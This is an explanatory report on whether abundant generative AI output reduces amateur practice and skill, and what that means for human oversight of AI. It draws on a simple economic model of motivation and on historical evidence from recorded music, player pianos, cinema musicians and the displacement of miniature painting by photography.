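# Does Abundant AI Output Crowd Out Amateur Practice and Skill?

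## The question, and the reasons people practise

Amateur practice means doing or training a skill mainly for its own sake, without pay. Amateurs include people who draw in the evenings, choir singers, teenagers who write small games and retired engineers who still like doing sums on paper. Since the nineteenth century, machines have made the products of such skills cheap. Photographs replaced many drawn portraits, and records replaced some of the music people played at home. Calculators, satellite navigation, and engines that beat every human player at chess and Go came later. Generative AI, which produces text, pictures, music or code on request, does this to many skills at once. As of December 2026, more than a billion people use AI. The strongest systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems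 in mathematics.

People who worry about what this does to human ability usually have a chain of three claims in mind:

1. Cheap machine output reduces practice.
2. Less practice reduces skill.
3. Less skill weakens people's oversight of the machines.

The worrying conclusion needs all of them, but any one can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

### How each claim can hold or fail

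Crowding out here means that people do less of an activity because a machine can make its product more cheaply or better. (Psychologists use the term for the loss of enjoyment when someone starts being paid for an activity.) Crowding out is not inevitable, since people still knit even though factory jumpers have long been cheap. A new tool can also bring people in. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026), on the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, describes both possibilities. Users who ask a chatbot privately stop posting questions, which leaves the regular answerers with less to answer, while novices who could not have written an answer before can now attempt one with the chatbot's help.

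If people practise less, they may also lose skill. Skill formation means gaining an ability through practice, and it is tested by what a person can later do without the tool. According to *Ontological deskilling* (2026), an article on doctors' expertise, one common explanation for the loss is that people who delegate a task miss the repetition and correction that maintained their skill. This usually starts with offloading, which means handing a mental step, such as a sum or a choice of route, to a tool.

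Deskilling is losing an ability because a tool now does the work. Never-skilling is failing to gain the ability because a tool did the work during the learning years. The difference matters when trying to remedy the problem, because someone who has lost a skill can at least remember what doing it well was like. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits both terms to Berzin and Topol, along with "mis-skilling", which means learning a machine's errors as if they were knowledge. It adds that expertise is uneven, so a doctor with decades of experience may still be close to a beginner when an unfamiliar kind of case comes in.

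Hours of practice are a poor guide to skill, because how learners use AI during those hours matters as much. In substitute use, the learner lets AI do the practice task. In complement use, the learner does the task and has AI explain, hint or check. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) found no overall effect of AI access on learning in two laboratory experiments with people learning to program. Students who had the AI generate solutions covered more topics but understood each one less well, while students who asked it for explanations understood more without covering more topics. This difference comes from exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. Still, it is a reason not to infer a loss of skill from a fall in practice alone, or to assume that skills are safe where practice has held up.

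Human oversight is people's ability to notice, judge and correct what an AI system does. The argument that it depends on practised skill goes back at least to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983. *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling* (Belshaw, 2026) summarises her argument that automating routine work leaves people with the rare, hard cases and removes the practice that kept them good enough to handle them. Belshaw also cites a Polish colonoscopy study, discussed in a later section, as a sign that experienced doctors can lose unaided skill. For trainees, BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) raises the concern about the differential, the list of diagnoses that could explain a patient's symptoms. If AI always drafts that list first, trainees never practise drafting one and may then be unable to spot what the AI's list has missed.

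But overseeing a task is different from performing it. Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that a task has become unnecessary, that a technique is no longer worth teaching, and that the practice which once formed a person's judgement no longer matters. The first two are often true. Yao argues that a physician need not work out every risk score by hand but must understand enough to notice when a number is clinically implausible. On this view, losing a skill weakens oversight only if people use that skill to judge the output, and this has to be established for each skill. Oversight can also fail when people still have all the skills they need, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking.

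### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Most evidence in this field takes one of three forms, and much of the confusion comes from using one form to answer a question that calls for another.

Participation counts record how many people do something, or how much they do it. Examples include choir membership, piano sales and the number of drawings uploaded to Pixiv, a Japanese art-sharing site discussed in a later section. These counts can show that an activity shrank, but not why. Generative AI adds another weakness, because an upload no longer implies that anybody drew anything, and uploads could rise even as people practise drawing less. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) makes the point more generally that AI can make it easier to complete a work without the person contributing more to its creative direction.

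Tests of unaided performance measure skill directly, by having a person do the task without the tool. This matters more now that finished work is such weak evidence of skill; in Yao's example, a student hands in a fluent essay and cannot explain its central claim. But a low score means little without a comparison, either with similar people who never had the tool or with the same people earlier on. A test of producing an answer also doesn't measure the ability to judge one. Somebody who can no longer do long division may still see at once that a restaurant bill is ten times too high.

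Difference-in-differences is a method for getting from a change to its cause. It estimates an effect by comparing the change in an exposed group with the change in a similar, less exposed group. Say that illustrators on some website post 100 pictures a day before an image generator appears and 80 a day afterwards, while wood carvers on the same site go from 100 posts to 95. (These numbers are invented.) Carvers face little competition from AI, so their fall of 5 stands in for whatever else was going on, such as a dull season or a rival website. The estimated effect of the generator on illustrators is

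$$(80 - 100) - (95 - 100) = -15$$

posts a day, not the 20 that a simple before-and-after count would give.

The method depends on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that illustrators and carvers would have changed by the same amount without the generator. Nobody can observe that directly. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a guide to the method for economists, recommends plotting the gap between the groups for each period, including those before the event. If the gap was already widening, the estimate is unreliable. A steady gap beforehand is only partly reassuring, since a small sample can hide a drift, so the guide also recommends reporting whether the check could have detected one and how far the conclusion would hold if the trends were not quite parallel. The comparison can also mislead if the generator affects the carvers. If AI pictures drive viewers off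 the whole site, the carvers are harmed too and the method understates the harm to illustrators, while if discouraged illustrators take up carving, it overstates it.

### A simple model of the decision to practise

Why would a cheap machine product make anybody stop an activity they do for its own sake? The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. The idea behind it is an old one in economics: Lakhani and Wolf (2005), in *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, cite the economists Lerner and Tirole for the rule that a programmer contributes to a free software project as long as the benefits exceed the costs. Applied to practice in general, a person practises when

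$$E + P + A + K > C$$

where *E* is enjoyment of the activity, *P* the value of the product (having the song, the drawing or the working program), *A* the value of an audience, *K* career prospects, and *C* the cost of the time, including the time it takes to learn. Cheap machine output lowers *P*, because there is now another way to get the product. It lowers *A* if listeners and viewers have more to choose from, and *K* if employers need fewer people with the skill. In this simple version it leaves *E* alone.

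Suppose a woman writes songs for her friends' weddings and a man plays the fiddle in his kitchen. Each gives up time worth 8. A music generator then halves the last three terms for each of them.

| | Enjoyment | Product | Audience | Career | Total | Cost | Practises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songwriter, before | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| Songwriter, after | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 7 | 8 | No |
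| Fiddler, before | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 8 | Yes |
| Fiddler, after | 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 8 | Yes |

The songwriter stops, though she likes writing songs as much as before, because enjoyment alone was never enough reason to spend her evenings on it. The fiddler enjoys playing enough to carry on even if the other three terms fell to zero.

The effect on a whole population depends on how many people are like the songwriter, whose benefits exceeded her cost by only 2. The fiddler's exceeded his cost by 4. We can call the amount by which a person's benefits exceed their cost their surplus. If 1,000 amateurs each lose 3 points of benefit, those whose surplus was 3 or less stop, and the rest continue. Participation falls by 40% if 400 people had a surplus that small, but by only 5% if 50 did. The technology and the loss per person are the same in both cases, so there is no reason to expect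 the same answer for drawing, chess and mental arithmetic.

AI tools can also change how much effort practice takes. Consider a man who wants to learn the guitar, with an enjoyment of 5, a product value of 1, an audience value of 1 and no career hopes. His total of 7 is less than the effort of 8, so he doesn't start. The generator lowers his total to 6, but if an AI tutor that explains chords and catches mistakes also reduces the effort to 5, he starts. The songwriter, at 7, would have kept going if a tutor had reduced her effort to 6. Whether AI reduces practice overall therefore depends on whether it pushes out more people than it brings in.

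A hobby also takes less effort when the tool does the practising. A songwriter who types a request and picks the best of ten results still appears in a participation count, but her skill does not grow.

### What is known about amateurs' reasons

The model's terms have a basis in research on leisure. In *Citizen Science as Serious Leisure*, the Canadian sociologist Robert Stebbins (2023) defines serious leisure as the systematic pursuit of an activity substantial and interesting enough for a person to build special skill and experience in it over years. He contrasts it with casual leisure, which is immediately pleasant and needs little training. He uses "amateur" more narrowly than this report does, only for people in fields that also have professionals, such as astronomy or music, and calls most other enthusiasts hobbyists.

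The benefits Stebbins lists, drawn mostly from research on amateurs, fit the model fairly well. Self-expression and a feeling of accomplishment belong under enjoyment, though that word understates what he considers the most powerful reward, the sense of having realised one's potential. He also lists social interaction, belonging, and lasting physical products such as a painting or a piece of furniture. He does not list jobs, and by a "career" in serious leisure he means progress within the activity itself.

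Stebbins's list does not show how much each reason matters. Contributors to open source software, whose code anyone may read and change, are the best-studied unpaid producers on this question. Lakhani and Wolf asked 684 developers in 287 projects to pick up to three reasons for taking part. Of these, 58.7% needed the program for themselves or their job, 44.9% found the code intellectually stimulating to write and 41.3% wanted to improve their skills. Professional status (17.5%) and reputation in the community (11%) were much less common reasons.

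When the researchers grouped respondents by their pattern of answers, two of the four groups looked much like the songwriter and the fiddler. In the first, 27% of the sample, every member needed the program for some purpose outside work. In the second, 29% of the sample, people took part mainly for the stimulation and to get better at programming, and hardly any of them needed the program. The respondents were software developers, about 40% of them in effect paid for the work, so these shares can't be assumed to hold for watercolour painters. They do show that both types exist in substantial numbers. The second group differs somewhat from the fiddler, because 72% of its members gave improving their skills as a reason, and some of the value of that improvement presumably depends on the skills staying useful.

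Nobody has measured directly how many amateurs are near the margin, but some events resemble experiments in which a single term changes. The product term drops to nothing when a contributor's need is met. Shah (2006), in *Motivation, Governance, and the Viability of Hybrid Forms*, followed two software communities whose members first joined because they needed some improvement to the program, and found that most left once they had it. For those who left, the other reasons were not enough to justify the effort of staying. AI that writes the improvement on request would remove the product term before the person joins. Stebbins, by contrast, reports that amateur scientists rarely lose interest. The two findings are compatible, since Stebbins describes people who are already committed, while Shah counted everyone who joined.

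*Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (Zhang and Zhu, 2011) tests the audience term even more cleanly, using a block that suddenly cut many people off from Chinese Wikipedia. Contributors outside the block could write exactly as before, but for a smaller community, and they reduced their contributions by 42.8% on average. This is causal evidence that unpaid contributors do much less when fewer people are there to see their work, although losing part of an audience to a block differs from having it distracted by a flood of machine-made articles.

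*Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) combined the results of 41 studies of open source and similar projects. Enjoyment correlated with actual effort at 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so it is associated with about 6% of the variation in effort. The correlations for reputation and money were similar, at 0.26 and 0.25. Enjoyment, belonging and altruism together did not predict effort better than reputation, career and money together. Older and much narrower evidence from Lakhani and Wolf is more encouraging for amateur practice, because they found that a sense of creativity was the strongest predictor of the hours people put in.

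In that analysis, reputation correlated with effort at 0.35 on platforms that display points, ranks or badges and at 0.00 on those that don't, although only three samples came from the latter. If that difference holds up, losing an audience should hurt most where people could see their audience. Enjoyment, belonging and altruism correlated at 0.49 with people's stated intention to continue, but at only 0.21 with what they did, and at 0.17 where the platform itself had recorded the work. Outside rewards showed almost no such gap. Amateurs who say they will keep drawing whatever AI does may be sincere, but their answers are a poor forecast of what they will do. There may be more songwriters and fewer fiddlers than people's own accounts suggest.

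The weakest part of the model is its assumption that abundant AI output doesn't affect enjoyment. Lakhani and Wolf draw on the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's idea of flow, the absorbed state people reach when a task's difficulty matches their skill; a task that is too easy bores them. Stebbins finds that part of the good feeling comes from having persevered. A tool that removes the difficulty could therefore remove some of the pleasure. Comparing their own work with AI output may also discourage people. In *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (2026), one creator feared that reliance on AI would bring feelings of defeat, and another expected the next generation of creators to shrink, though these are the views of two individuals in an interview study.

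Enjoyment also changes with practice, which may be the most important complication. Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, asked 242 open source contributors why they had started and why they continued. The share of answers citing a need for the software fell from 29.0% to 21.7%, while the share citing fun rose from 9.2% to 18.9%. Nearly a fifth of those who had started because they needed the software now gave fun as a reason for staying. The survey reached only people who had stayed, and they were recalling motives from years before, so it probably overstates the shift towards enjoyment. But if many people start because they want the product and only later learn to love the activity, a machine that supplies the product takes away their reason to begin.

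## Recorded music and playing at home

Recorded music is an early and large case of a machine supplying what amateurs used to supply. In 1880, a family that wanted music in the evening needed someone in the house, or a guest, who could sing or play. The phonograph and the player piano changed that over the next few decades. The phonograph played back sound from a cylinder or disc, while the player piano worked its own keys by following holes punched in a roll of paper. Prices soon came within reach of ordinary families. *How Users Define New Media*, a history of the early phonograph, lists a home machine at $10 in 1896 and a toy model at $3 in 1900.

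### Sousa's prediction and what he wanted from it

The bandleader and march composer John Philip Sousa (1906), in *The Menace of Mechanical Music*, predicted that these machines would put an end to amateur playing. In his account, children put up with practice because they have to practise to have music at home. Once they can have the music without the work, they grow indifferent to practising, and in time the amateur "disappears entirely", followed by the music teachers, until only the machine and the professional remain. In terms of the previous section's model, Sousa thought that the product was most of the reason people played. He also thought that only a living performer, not a record, could make anybody want to learn.

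Sousa's evidence was thin. He wrote that families were buying fewer of the cheaper instruments than before. He also cited a London writer who had noticed less music in British homes, though that writer blamed both the phonograph and young women's new enthusiasm for sport. Testifying to Congress a few months earlier, Sousa had recalled young people singing outside every house on summer evenings in his boyhood, and complained that during two recent summers at a yacht harbour he had heard gramophones but no one singing.

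*John Philip Sousa and "The Menace of Mechanical Music"* (Warfield, 2009) summarises a published reply by Paul Cromelin, vice president of the Columbia Phonograph Company. Cromelin doubted that mediocre pianists would vanish, and saw no loss if they did, since households would be free of "the horrors of scales and exercises". He also argued that records would increase amateur music, because a gifted person with little money, living far from any city, could now take singing lessons from the greatest artists alive. Some newspapers agreed, and one described children gathering round the machine and learning to sing the new songs correctly.

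Cromelin sold phonographs, and Sousa had a financial interest too. At the time a record company could buy one copy of a march, record it and sell thousands of discs without paying the composer anything. Composers were backing a copyright bill to change this, and they recruited Sousa as their celebrity spokesman. Warfield shows that Sousa first tried legal and fairness arguments. Long experience of copyright disputes had taught him that neither would persuade a public that liked cheap music, so he added the argument that recordings threatened amateur playing. Amateurs also bought his sheet music to play at home and then bought tickets to hear his band. Warfield concludes that money was the main motive for the article, though the worry about amateurs may have been sincere.

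Sousa admitted in the article that he had a personal interest and that the copyright bill had prompted him to write it. His remedy did not match the danger he described. One newspaper pointed out straight away that a royalty would not abolish the phonograph. Congress passed the law in 1909 and composers got two cents a record, but the position of amateurs did not change.

None of this makes the prediction wrong. It does mean that neither man's word counts for much as evidence.

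### What the piano figures show

Pianos offer the best available test. They were expensive, they stood in the home, and the US census counted how many the factories made.

Piano sales were rising alongside phonograph production when Sousa voiced his pessimism. According to Bluebook of Pianos' *U.S. Piano Sales History*, Americans bought 171,138 new pianos in 1900 and 364,545 in 1909, so sales more than doubled in the decade when the phonograph became a household object. American factories made 344,681 phonographs in 1909, nearly as many as the pianos sold that year, according to a census figure reported in The Talking Machine World's *Growth of the Talking Machine Industry* (1911).

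Sousa had a better case on the cheaper instruments. The Standard's *U. S. Musical Statistics*, a newspaper summary of the same census, reports that the output of a group of makers whose products included guitars, banjos, mandolins, violins and brass was worth 7.3% less in 1909 than in 1904. The number of reed organs made, the small pedal-pumped kind found in many parlours, fell by 39.9% in the ten years to 1909. But some families may have bought a piano instead, and the figure for the other instruments combines town bands' cornets with children's banjos.

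More seriously, the piano totals include self-playing pianos, which are among the machines Sousa was complaining about. The table separates these from ordinary pianos. The 1909 row uses The Standard's figures, which are based on a slightly wider count than the 364,545 above. For the later rows, *Demise of the Player Piano* (Dyer, 2001) gives the census totals and the number of self-playing pianos, and the number of ordinary pianos is the difference.

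| Year | All pianos | Self-playing | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 374,154 | about 34,500 | about 339,700 |
| 1921 | 221,210 | 114,288 | 106,922 |
| 1923 | 347,589 | 194,855 | 152,734 |
| 1925 | 306,584 | 168,393 | 138,191 |
| 1927 | 218,140 | 95,454 | 122,686 |
| 1929 | 130,973 | 37,004 | 93,969 |
| 1931 | 51,370 | 2,744 | 48,626 |

The total number of pianos made fell by only 7% between 1909 and 1923, but the number of ordinary pianos fell by 55%, while the population grew by nearly a quarter. Fabricant (1940), in *The Output of Individual Manufacturing Industries*, dates the peak for ordinary uprights to 1909, for self-playing uprights to 1923 and for grands to 1925. The trade did very well out of the change by selling self-playing pianos, which buyers did not have to learn to play. Fabricant's index of piano output was about a third higher in 1923 than in 1909, even though fewer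 pianos were made, presumably because the index gives more weight to expensive instruments.

It is harder to say how much practice was lost, because a player piano also works as an ordinary piano. The supply of new pianos for practising fell by 55% if nobody played the player pianos by hand, but by only 7% if someone did in every family that owned one. Nobody recorded where the true figure lay between those limits. The Henry Ford's *Player Piano, 1910-1920*, a museum note on one of these instruments, describes the buyers as people who wanted piano music at home without many hours of practice. This suggests the true figure was closer to 55%, but it is a curator's one-line description, not a survey.

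The steady total also leaves unclear whether self-playing pianos crowded out practice. The obvious reading is that they did, because the sort of family that would once have bought an ordinary piano now bought a self-playing one. But the figures would look the same if would-be pianists had given up pianos for some other reason while people who had never meant to learn bought self-playing ones. In that case, the machine found new buyers without harming anyone's playing.

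Between 1923 and 1929, sales of self-playing pianos fell by 81%, while sales of ordinary pianos fell by 38%. Self-playing pianos accounted for nearly three quarters of the fall in total annual sales. The crash in piano sales in the late 1920s is therefore weak evidence that people had stopped wanting to play.

### Why people stopped buying pianos

A Harvard Business School analysis from the time, which Dyer quotes, collected the industry's own explanations: cars and films gave people something to do outside the house, city families were moving into apartments, the phonograph and radio had improved, and a piano no longer marked a family's social position as it once had.

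Of these, only the phonograph and radio count as crowding out, because they produce music. The player piano, which the list omits, also counts. A car gives people something else to do with an evening they might have spent at the piano, small apartments make the instrument a nuisance, and a loss of prestige makes playing for an audience less rewarding. Any of these last three would cut piano sales even if nobody had invented recording.

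Dyer points out that the Depression cannot have started the decline in piano sales, since the stock market crashed in late October 1929 and sales that year were already 62% below their 1923 level. The Depression surely made the decline worse, and sales reached their low of 27,274 pianos in 1932.

Radio arrived too late to explain the first big fall in sales of ordinary pianos, since regular broadcasting began around 1920. Self-playing pianos rose from about a tenth of sales in 1909 to about half by 1919, according to a contributor to the Mechanical Music Digest, an enthusiasts' archive, who read the shares off a chart by the piano historian Craig Roell. Total sales in 1919 were 336,547, so roughly 170,000 were ordinary pianos, half as many as in 1909. Radio is a much more likely cause of the player piano's collapse, because it provided music with even less effort and no rolls to buy.

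The phonograph is the hardest cause to assess because it was spreading throughout the period, including the years when piano sales doubled. Sales might have been higher without it, but these figures would not show that.

The limited space in apartments seems to have affected piano sales. *The Piano Shop*, a 1926 guide now hosted by Mechanical Music Digest, praised the very small uprights that the trade was already making for apartments. It also repeated a prediction that 1926 would be the best year for pianos since the century began, but sales fell by 29% between 1925 and 1927. According to a history on Bluebook of Pianos, nearly half of the pianos made in the United States in 1947 were no more than 37 inches high. Making pianos shorter would not have helped if people had lost all interest in playing.

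The figures above count only new pianos, but a piano lasts for decades, so sales can fall even when just as many homes have one. In an invented example, the number of homes with a piano in a town rises from 300 to 500 over ten years, and each piano lasts 40 years. Shops sell about 30 new pianos a year during the rise, 20 to new owners and 10 as replacements. Once ownership settles at 500, they sell only 12 or 13 a year. Sales have dropped by more than half, although no home has lost its piano and nobody has stopped playing. Children can also learn on second-hand pianos, which don't add to the count of new ones. After 25 years of heavy sales there must have been a great many second-hand pianos, so some of the fall in the 1920s probably reflects a saturated market.

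Later sales also count against a one-way decline. They recovered from the low of 1932 to 159,824 in 1941 and reached 282,172 in 1978, by which time records, radio and television were in nearly every home. Sales per person in 1978 were still less than a third of the 1909 level, and by 2007 total sales had fallen to 62,536.

The strongest evidence for crowding out comes from 1909 to 1919, when ordinary pianos gave way to a close substitute while the combined total hardly changed. Nobody has a clean comparison for the phonograph, radio or cars because they reached much the same families in much the same years, which rules out a difference-in-differences estimate.

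### Musicians who played for a living

Recording harmed paid musicians much faster and more clearly than it affected playing at home. Silent films needed live accompaniment, and in 1928 American cinemas employed about 20,000 musicians to provide it. Sound films then replaced live accompaniment with recorded music. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a history of the change, quotes a government estimate that 9,885 of these musicians, about half, lost their jobs within two years. In New York City, the number of cinema musicians fell from 3,200 in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931.

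Cinema owners were not short of money when they dismissed their orchestras, at least at first, although the dismissals overlapped with the Depression. The general manager of the Fox studio said in July 1929 that cinemas were doing 30% more business than the year before, and the film industry continued to prosper in the first years of the slump.

Some people gained. Studios hired orchestras, songwriters moved to Hollywood on well-paid contracts, and cinemas needed more projectionists to run the sound equipment. But one studio orchestra could supply every cinema that showed the film, and the projection jobs did not go to the musicians who had lost work. One pianist who had earned about $40 a week in a small cinema had been out of work since October 1930 and had taken a civil service exam, hoping to become a translator.

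Half of these jobs vanished in about two years, while whatever change there was in home piano playing took decades. A likely explanation is that different people were deciding. A cinema owner wanted only the accompaniment, and had no reason to keep the violinist once a machine could supply it more cheaply. An amateur like the fiddler in the previous section enjoys playing, and so still has a reason to do it.

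The arrival of television provides a cleaner test. *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (2023), by the economist Felix Koenig, uses a difference-in-differences comparison based on the different times at which stations opened across the United States. After a local station opened, pay rose sharply for the very top entertainers, while those below star level did worse. The best performers could now reach a whole region at once, and middling ones had to compete with them.

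Amateur playing doesn't seem to have declined along with work for middling professionals. As television spread, yearly sales of new pianos rose from 175,511 in 1950 to 199,600 in 1959 and 245,600 in 1965. Incomes were rising and there were many children, so the increase shouldn't be credited to television. Still, it is a reason not to infer what happened to amateurs from the job market for musicians. One plausible link between the two is that fewer jobs for ordinary musicians gave parents less reason to pay for lessons in the hope that their child would make a living from music, but how many families reasoned this way is unknown.

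### Learning from records, and amateurs now

Cromelin's claim that records would produce more musicians had many supporters. In 1927 the writer Robert Haven Schauffler described an imaginary town where one family buys some dance records, moves on to classical music, digs out its forgotten instruments and starts to play. Soon the whole town is performing, neighbours stop feuding, and public drunkenness declines. Because the story is invented, it is good evidence of what admirers of the phonograph hoped for, but not of how its owners behaved.

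Some people did learn by playing along with records, though. The jazz cornettist Bix Beiderbecke taught himself this way as a teenager in Iowa. This is complement use, with the record as the example to follow, and it contradicts Sousa's view that only a live performer can inspire a student. It worked because a record preserves somebody's playing, which another person can try to copy. A track from a music generator, of the kind now filling streaming services such as Deezer, may not contain anyone's playing.

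Records also gave amateurs new things to do. *The Amateur in the Age of Mechanical Music*, by the musicologist Mark Katz (2012), follows the amateur from the worries of the early twentieth century to music video games and music made on mobile phones. How much of this counts as practising music is debatable. A person pressing coloured buttons on a plastic guitar in time with a song is practising a skill, but not how to play the guitar. The evidence fits fairly well with the view in Covach and Flory's textbook *What's That Sound?* that parlour piano recitals and town bands have clearly declined since Sousa's time, but that he was wrong about what technology would do to amateur musicians in general.

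He was wrong that they would disappear. In the 2022 Survey of Public Participation in the Arts, which the National Endowment for the Arts runs with the US Census Bureau, 20% of American adults had sung in the past year and 11%, or more than 25 million people, had played an instrument. Across all the arts, 52% had made or performed something. These figures include people who did so only once in the year, so they don't show how many practice regularly.

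Nobody can know whether 11% is a large fall from the time before the phonograph. The survey began in 1982, and pollsters only started to question representative samples in the 1930s, when phonographs had been in American homes for about forty years. Before that, census officials asked people about their paid occupations and factories about their output, so the records include professional pianists and the pianos that factories made, but not the amateurs who played at home. Nobody tested how well those amateurs played, either, so the history of the piano cannot show whether the average amateur became less skilled.

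Singing is the hardest kind of amateur music to track through purchases, because it requires none. Its decline was also Sousa's main complaint to Congress. People may really have stopped singing in his yacht harbour, but the piano figures could never confirm or refute it.

The piano is also a poor guide to the present because it now makes up a small share of the market for music products. *The U.S. Acoustic Piano Market*, a data page from about 2024 by the trade publisher Music Trades, puts American acoustic piano sales at $660 million, less than 8% of an $8.8 billion market that also includes other instruments, DJ gear and recording software. In 1909 a household that wanted to make music very often bought a piano, whereas a teenager today may buy a guitar or a microphone, or just use a laptop they already have.

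## Photography, portrait painting and drawing

Photography ruined the skilled trade of miniature painting within about thirty years, but it gave a new hobby to far more people than had worked in the trade. Miniaturists painted portraits small enough to hold in the hand or wear in a locket, usually in watercolour on ivory by the nineteenth century. Photography was a difficult hobby at first, but camera makers gradually made it much easier. Many more people make portraits now than in 1839, though very few of them could paint one.

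### What the daguerreotype offered

The French state made Louis Daguerre's process public in 1839. It produced a single picture on a silvered plate, which the operator made sensitive to light with iodine and developed with mercury vapour.

A daguerreotype was in some ways worse than a painted miniature. It had no colour unless somebody tinted it, and viewers had to turn the plate to find the pale grey image, as Benjamin (1999) notes in his 1931 essay *Little History of Photography*. Sitters had to keep still for so long that studios supported them with head clamps and knee braces. But the likeness was exact, and most clients cared more about accuracy than art, according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art's *The Daguerreian Age in France*. It also took only one sitting, while a miniaturist spent days or weeks painting a face.

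Price mattered even more once the market grew. According to a chapter by the French photographer and critic Gisèle Freund, reprinted in The Charnel-House's *The golden age of bourgeois portraiture before the rise of photography* (2015), Marseille had four or five miniaturists in about 1850, and the two best known each painted about 50 portraits a year. Within a few years the city had nearly 50 photographers, who each averaged 1,200 pictures a year and charged 15 gold francs, a tenth of the price of a painted portrait.

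These figures imply that output rose from at most 250 portraits a year to about 60,000. They are rough, since Freund took them from a paper read to the city's statistical society in 1868. Even so, while the photographers took the miniaturists' few customers, nearly all of their portraits must have gone to people who would never have paid for a miniature.

### The decline of the miniature

London's Royal Academy showed more than 300 miniatures at its annual exhibition in 1830 and only 33 in 1870. The exhibition had over 200 in 1838, according to Quennell's *The English Miniature* (1982), and miniatures had become rare there by the late 1850s, according to Lester's *The Renaissance of Miniature Painting*.

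The drop from 300 to 200 came before anybody could buy a daguerreotype. The two counts come from different writers, who may not have counted the same things, but there are other reasons to think miniatures were already in decline. Freund describes an earlier machine, the physiognotrace, which a French engraver built in 1786. The operator traced the sitter's profile through an eyepiece while jointed rods copied the movement at a smaller scale for engraving. The Paris Salon showed 100 of these portraits in 1793 and about 600 three years later. Some miniaturists lost so much work that they took up the machine. Freund also thinks the middle classes lost interest in an aristocratic kind of picture as they became more secure.

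The steepest part of the fall matches the arrival of cheap photography more closely than the invention of photography. Gernsheim (1962), in *Creative Photography*, counts only about a dozen portrait studios in London in 1851, twelve years after the daguerreotype was introduced. There were 66 in 1855, 155 in 1857 and 284 in 1866. This growth came from the collodion process, a wet-chemical method using glass plates, introduced in 1851. It was several times faster than earlier processes and cheaper than the daguerreotype, and from the end of 1854 no patent restricted its use in England.

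This makes contemporary complaints hard to interpret. In about 1845 the miniaturist Alfred Tidey painted a picture of a boy with white mice. Many people admired it, but nobody offered to buy it, and he wrote that photography was threatening to annihilate his art. But the picture was a scene from everyday life, not a commissioned portrait, and London had very few photographers then, so photography probably wasn't the reason it didn't sell. His forecast was still correct. In 1865 the director of the South Kensington Museum, now the V&A, wrote that miniature painting had "suddenly collapsed before the cheap mechanical processes of photography".

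The loss probably fell heavily on women. According to the Royal Academy Chronicle's *The Royal Academy Summer Exhibition*, 20 of the 31 portraits by women at the Academy's 1812 exhibition were miniatures, and some of these women had royal patrons.

### Painters who became photographers

Benjamin writes that most miniaturists had already become professional photographers by 1840. He gives no count, and the date must be too early, because Gernsheim dates Europe's first public portrait studio to March 1841. Other accounts give no numbers either. The Metropolitan Museum of Art reports that many miniaturists in the United States gave up, while others coloured photographs or bought photographic equipment to sell both kinds of portrait. Fine Books Magazine says that most portrait painters ended up colouring photographs by hand. It quotes Harper's Weekly, which in 1857 called the old methods of portrait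 painting "as completely defunct as is navigation by the stars", although ships still depended on the stars at the time.

Gernsheim reprints an advertisement by one miniaturist who did switch to photography, Lorenzo Henry Russell of Manchester. Russell claimed that his photographs on white glass equalled ivory miniatures. He also advertised himself as a singing teacher, phrenologist, taxidermist and mesmerist. Presumably many others combined several jobs to make a living, though less unusual ones.

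Many of the best early photographers were trained artists. Former painters were by far the largest group among the cultured amateurs whom Gernsheim credits with the finest work in Britain and France. He lists only people who succeeded, so we can't tell from his list what share of painters managed the switch to photography. But some of these painters had completed their studies, which counts against the poet Charles Baudelaire's claim in 1859 that photography was the refuge of the painter "too ill-endowed or too lazy to complete his studies".

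Benjamin and Gernsheim disagree about which skills the miniaturists carried over into photography. Benjamin credits their training as craftsmen more than their artistic background, while Gernsheim stresses taste and a critical eye formed by classical art. The case of the painters who coloured photographs is simpler, because they still used a brush, although a photograph taken by someone else had replaced the drawing.

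Hand-painted portraits did not disappear. Rich clients continued to commission oil paintings, and Gernsheim complains that John Singer Sargent got a thousand guineas for painting a group of officers when a one-guinea photograph would have done the job better. Miniatures also came back. Enthusiasts founded a society of miniature painters in London in 1896, and Lester says that its annual exhibition now has around 700 works, including landscapes and still lifes. A portrait by one of its leading members can cost nearly £2,000. People who commission one today must be paying for the handwork, since they already have plenty of likenesses on their phones.

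### What happened to amateur drawing

Amateurs who drew are even harder to count than those who played music at home, because there is no count of sketchbooks like the piano census.

People learned to draw both as a practical skill and as a way to impress others. According to Davis Publications' *Roots of Art Education Practice*, John Gadsby Chapman's *The American Drawing-Book*, a much reprinted nineteenth-century manual, recommended drawing as a pleasurable accomplishment and as practical training for eye and hand. An accomplishment was a polite skill, like playing the harp, that well-off families wanted their daughters to have. In *The Role of Drawing in the Education of Women*, McCune notes that some young women acquired only the appearance of this skill, and gives the example of the Miss Beauforts in *Sanditon*, the novel Jane Austen was writing in 1817, who put on a graceful show of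 making art.

The main history of the subject is *Learning to Draw* by the art historian Ann Bermingham. Kay Dian Kriz's review in caa.reviews summarises Bermingham's argument that photography eventually turned amateur drawing into a purely aesthetic practice with no social or practical value. In terms of the model in the first section, the product was no longer a reason to draw. A traveller who wanted a record of a view could now get a better one from a camera.

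Two of photography's inventors wanted pictures much more than they wanted to draw them. Nicéphore Niépce, who took the first surviving photograph in 1826, had hoped to make lithographs but drew too badly, so he looked for a chemical way to fix the image. William Henry Fox Talbot tried to sketch in Italy in 1833 with a camera lucida, a prism that lets an artist see the scene and the paper at once. Henderson, in *William Henry Fox Talbot*, quotes his complaint that the "faithless pencil" had left only melancholy traces.

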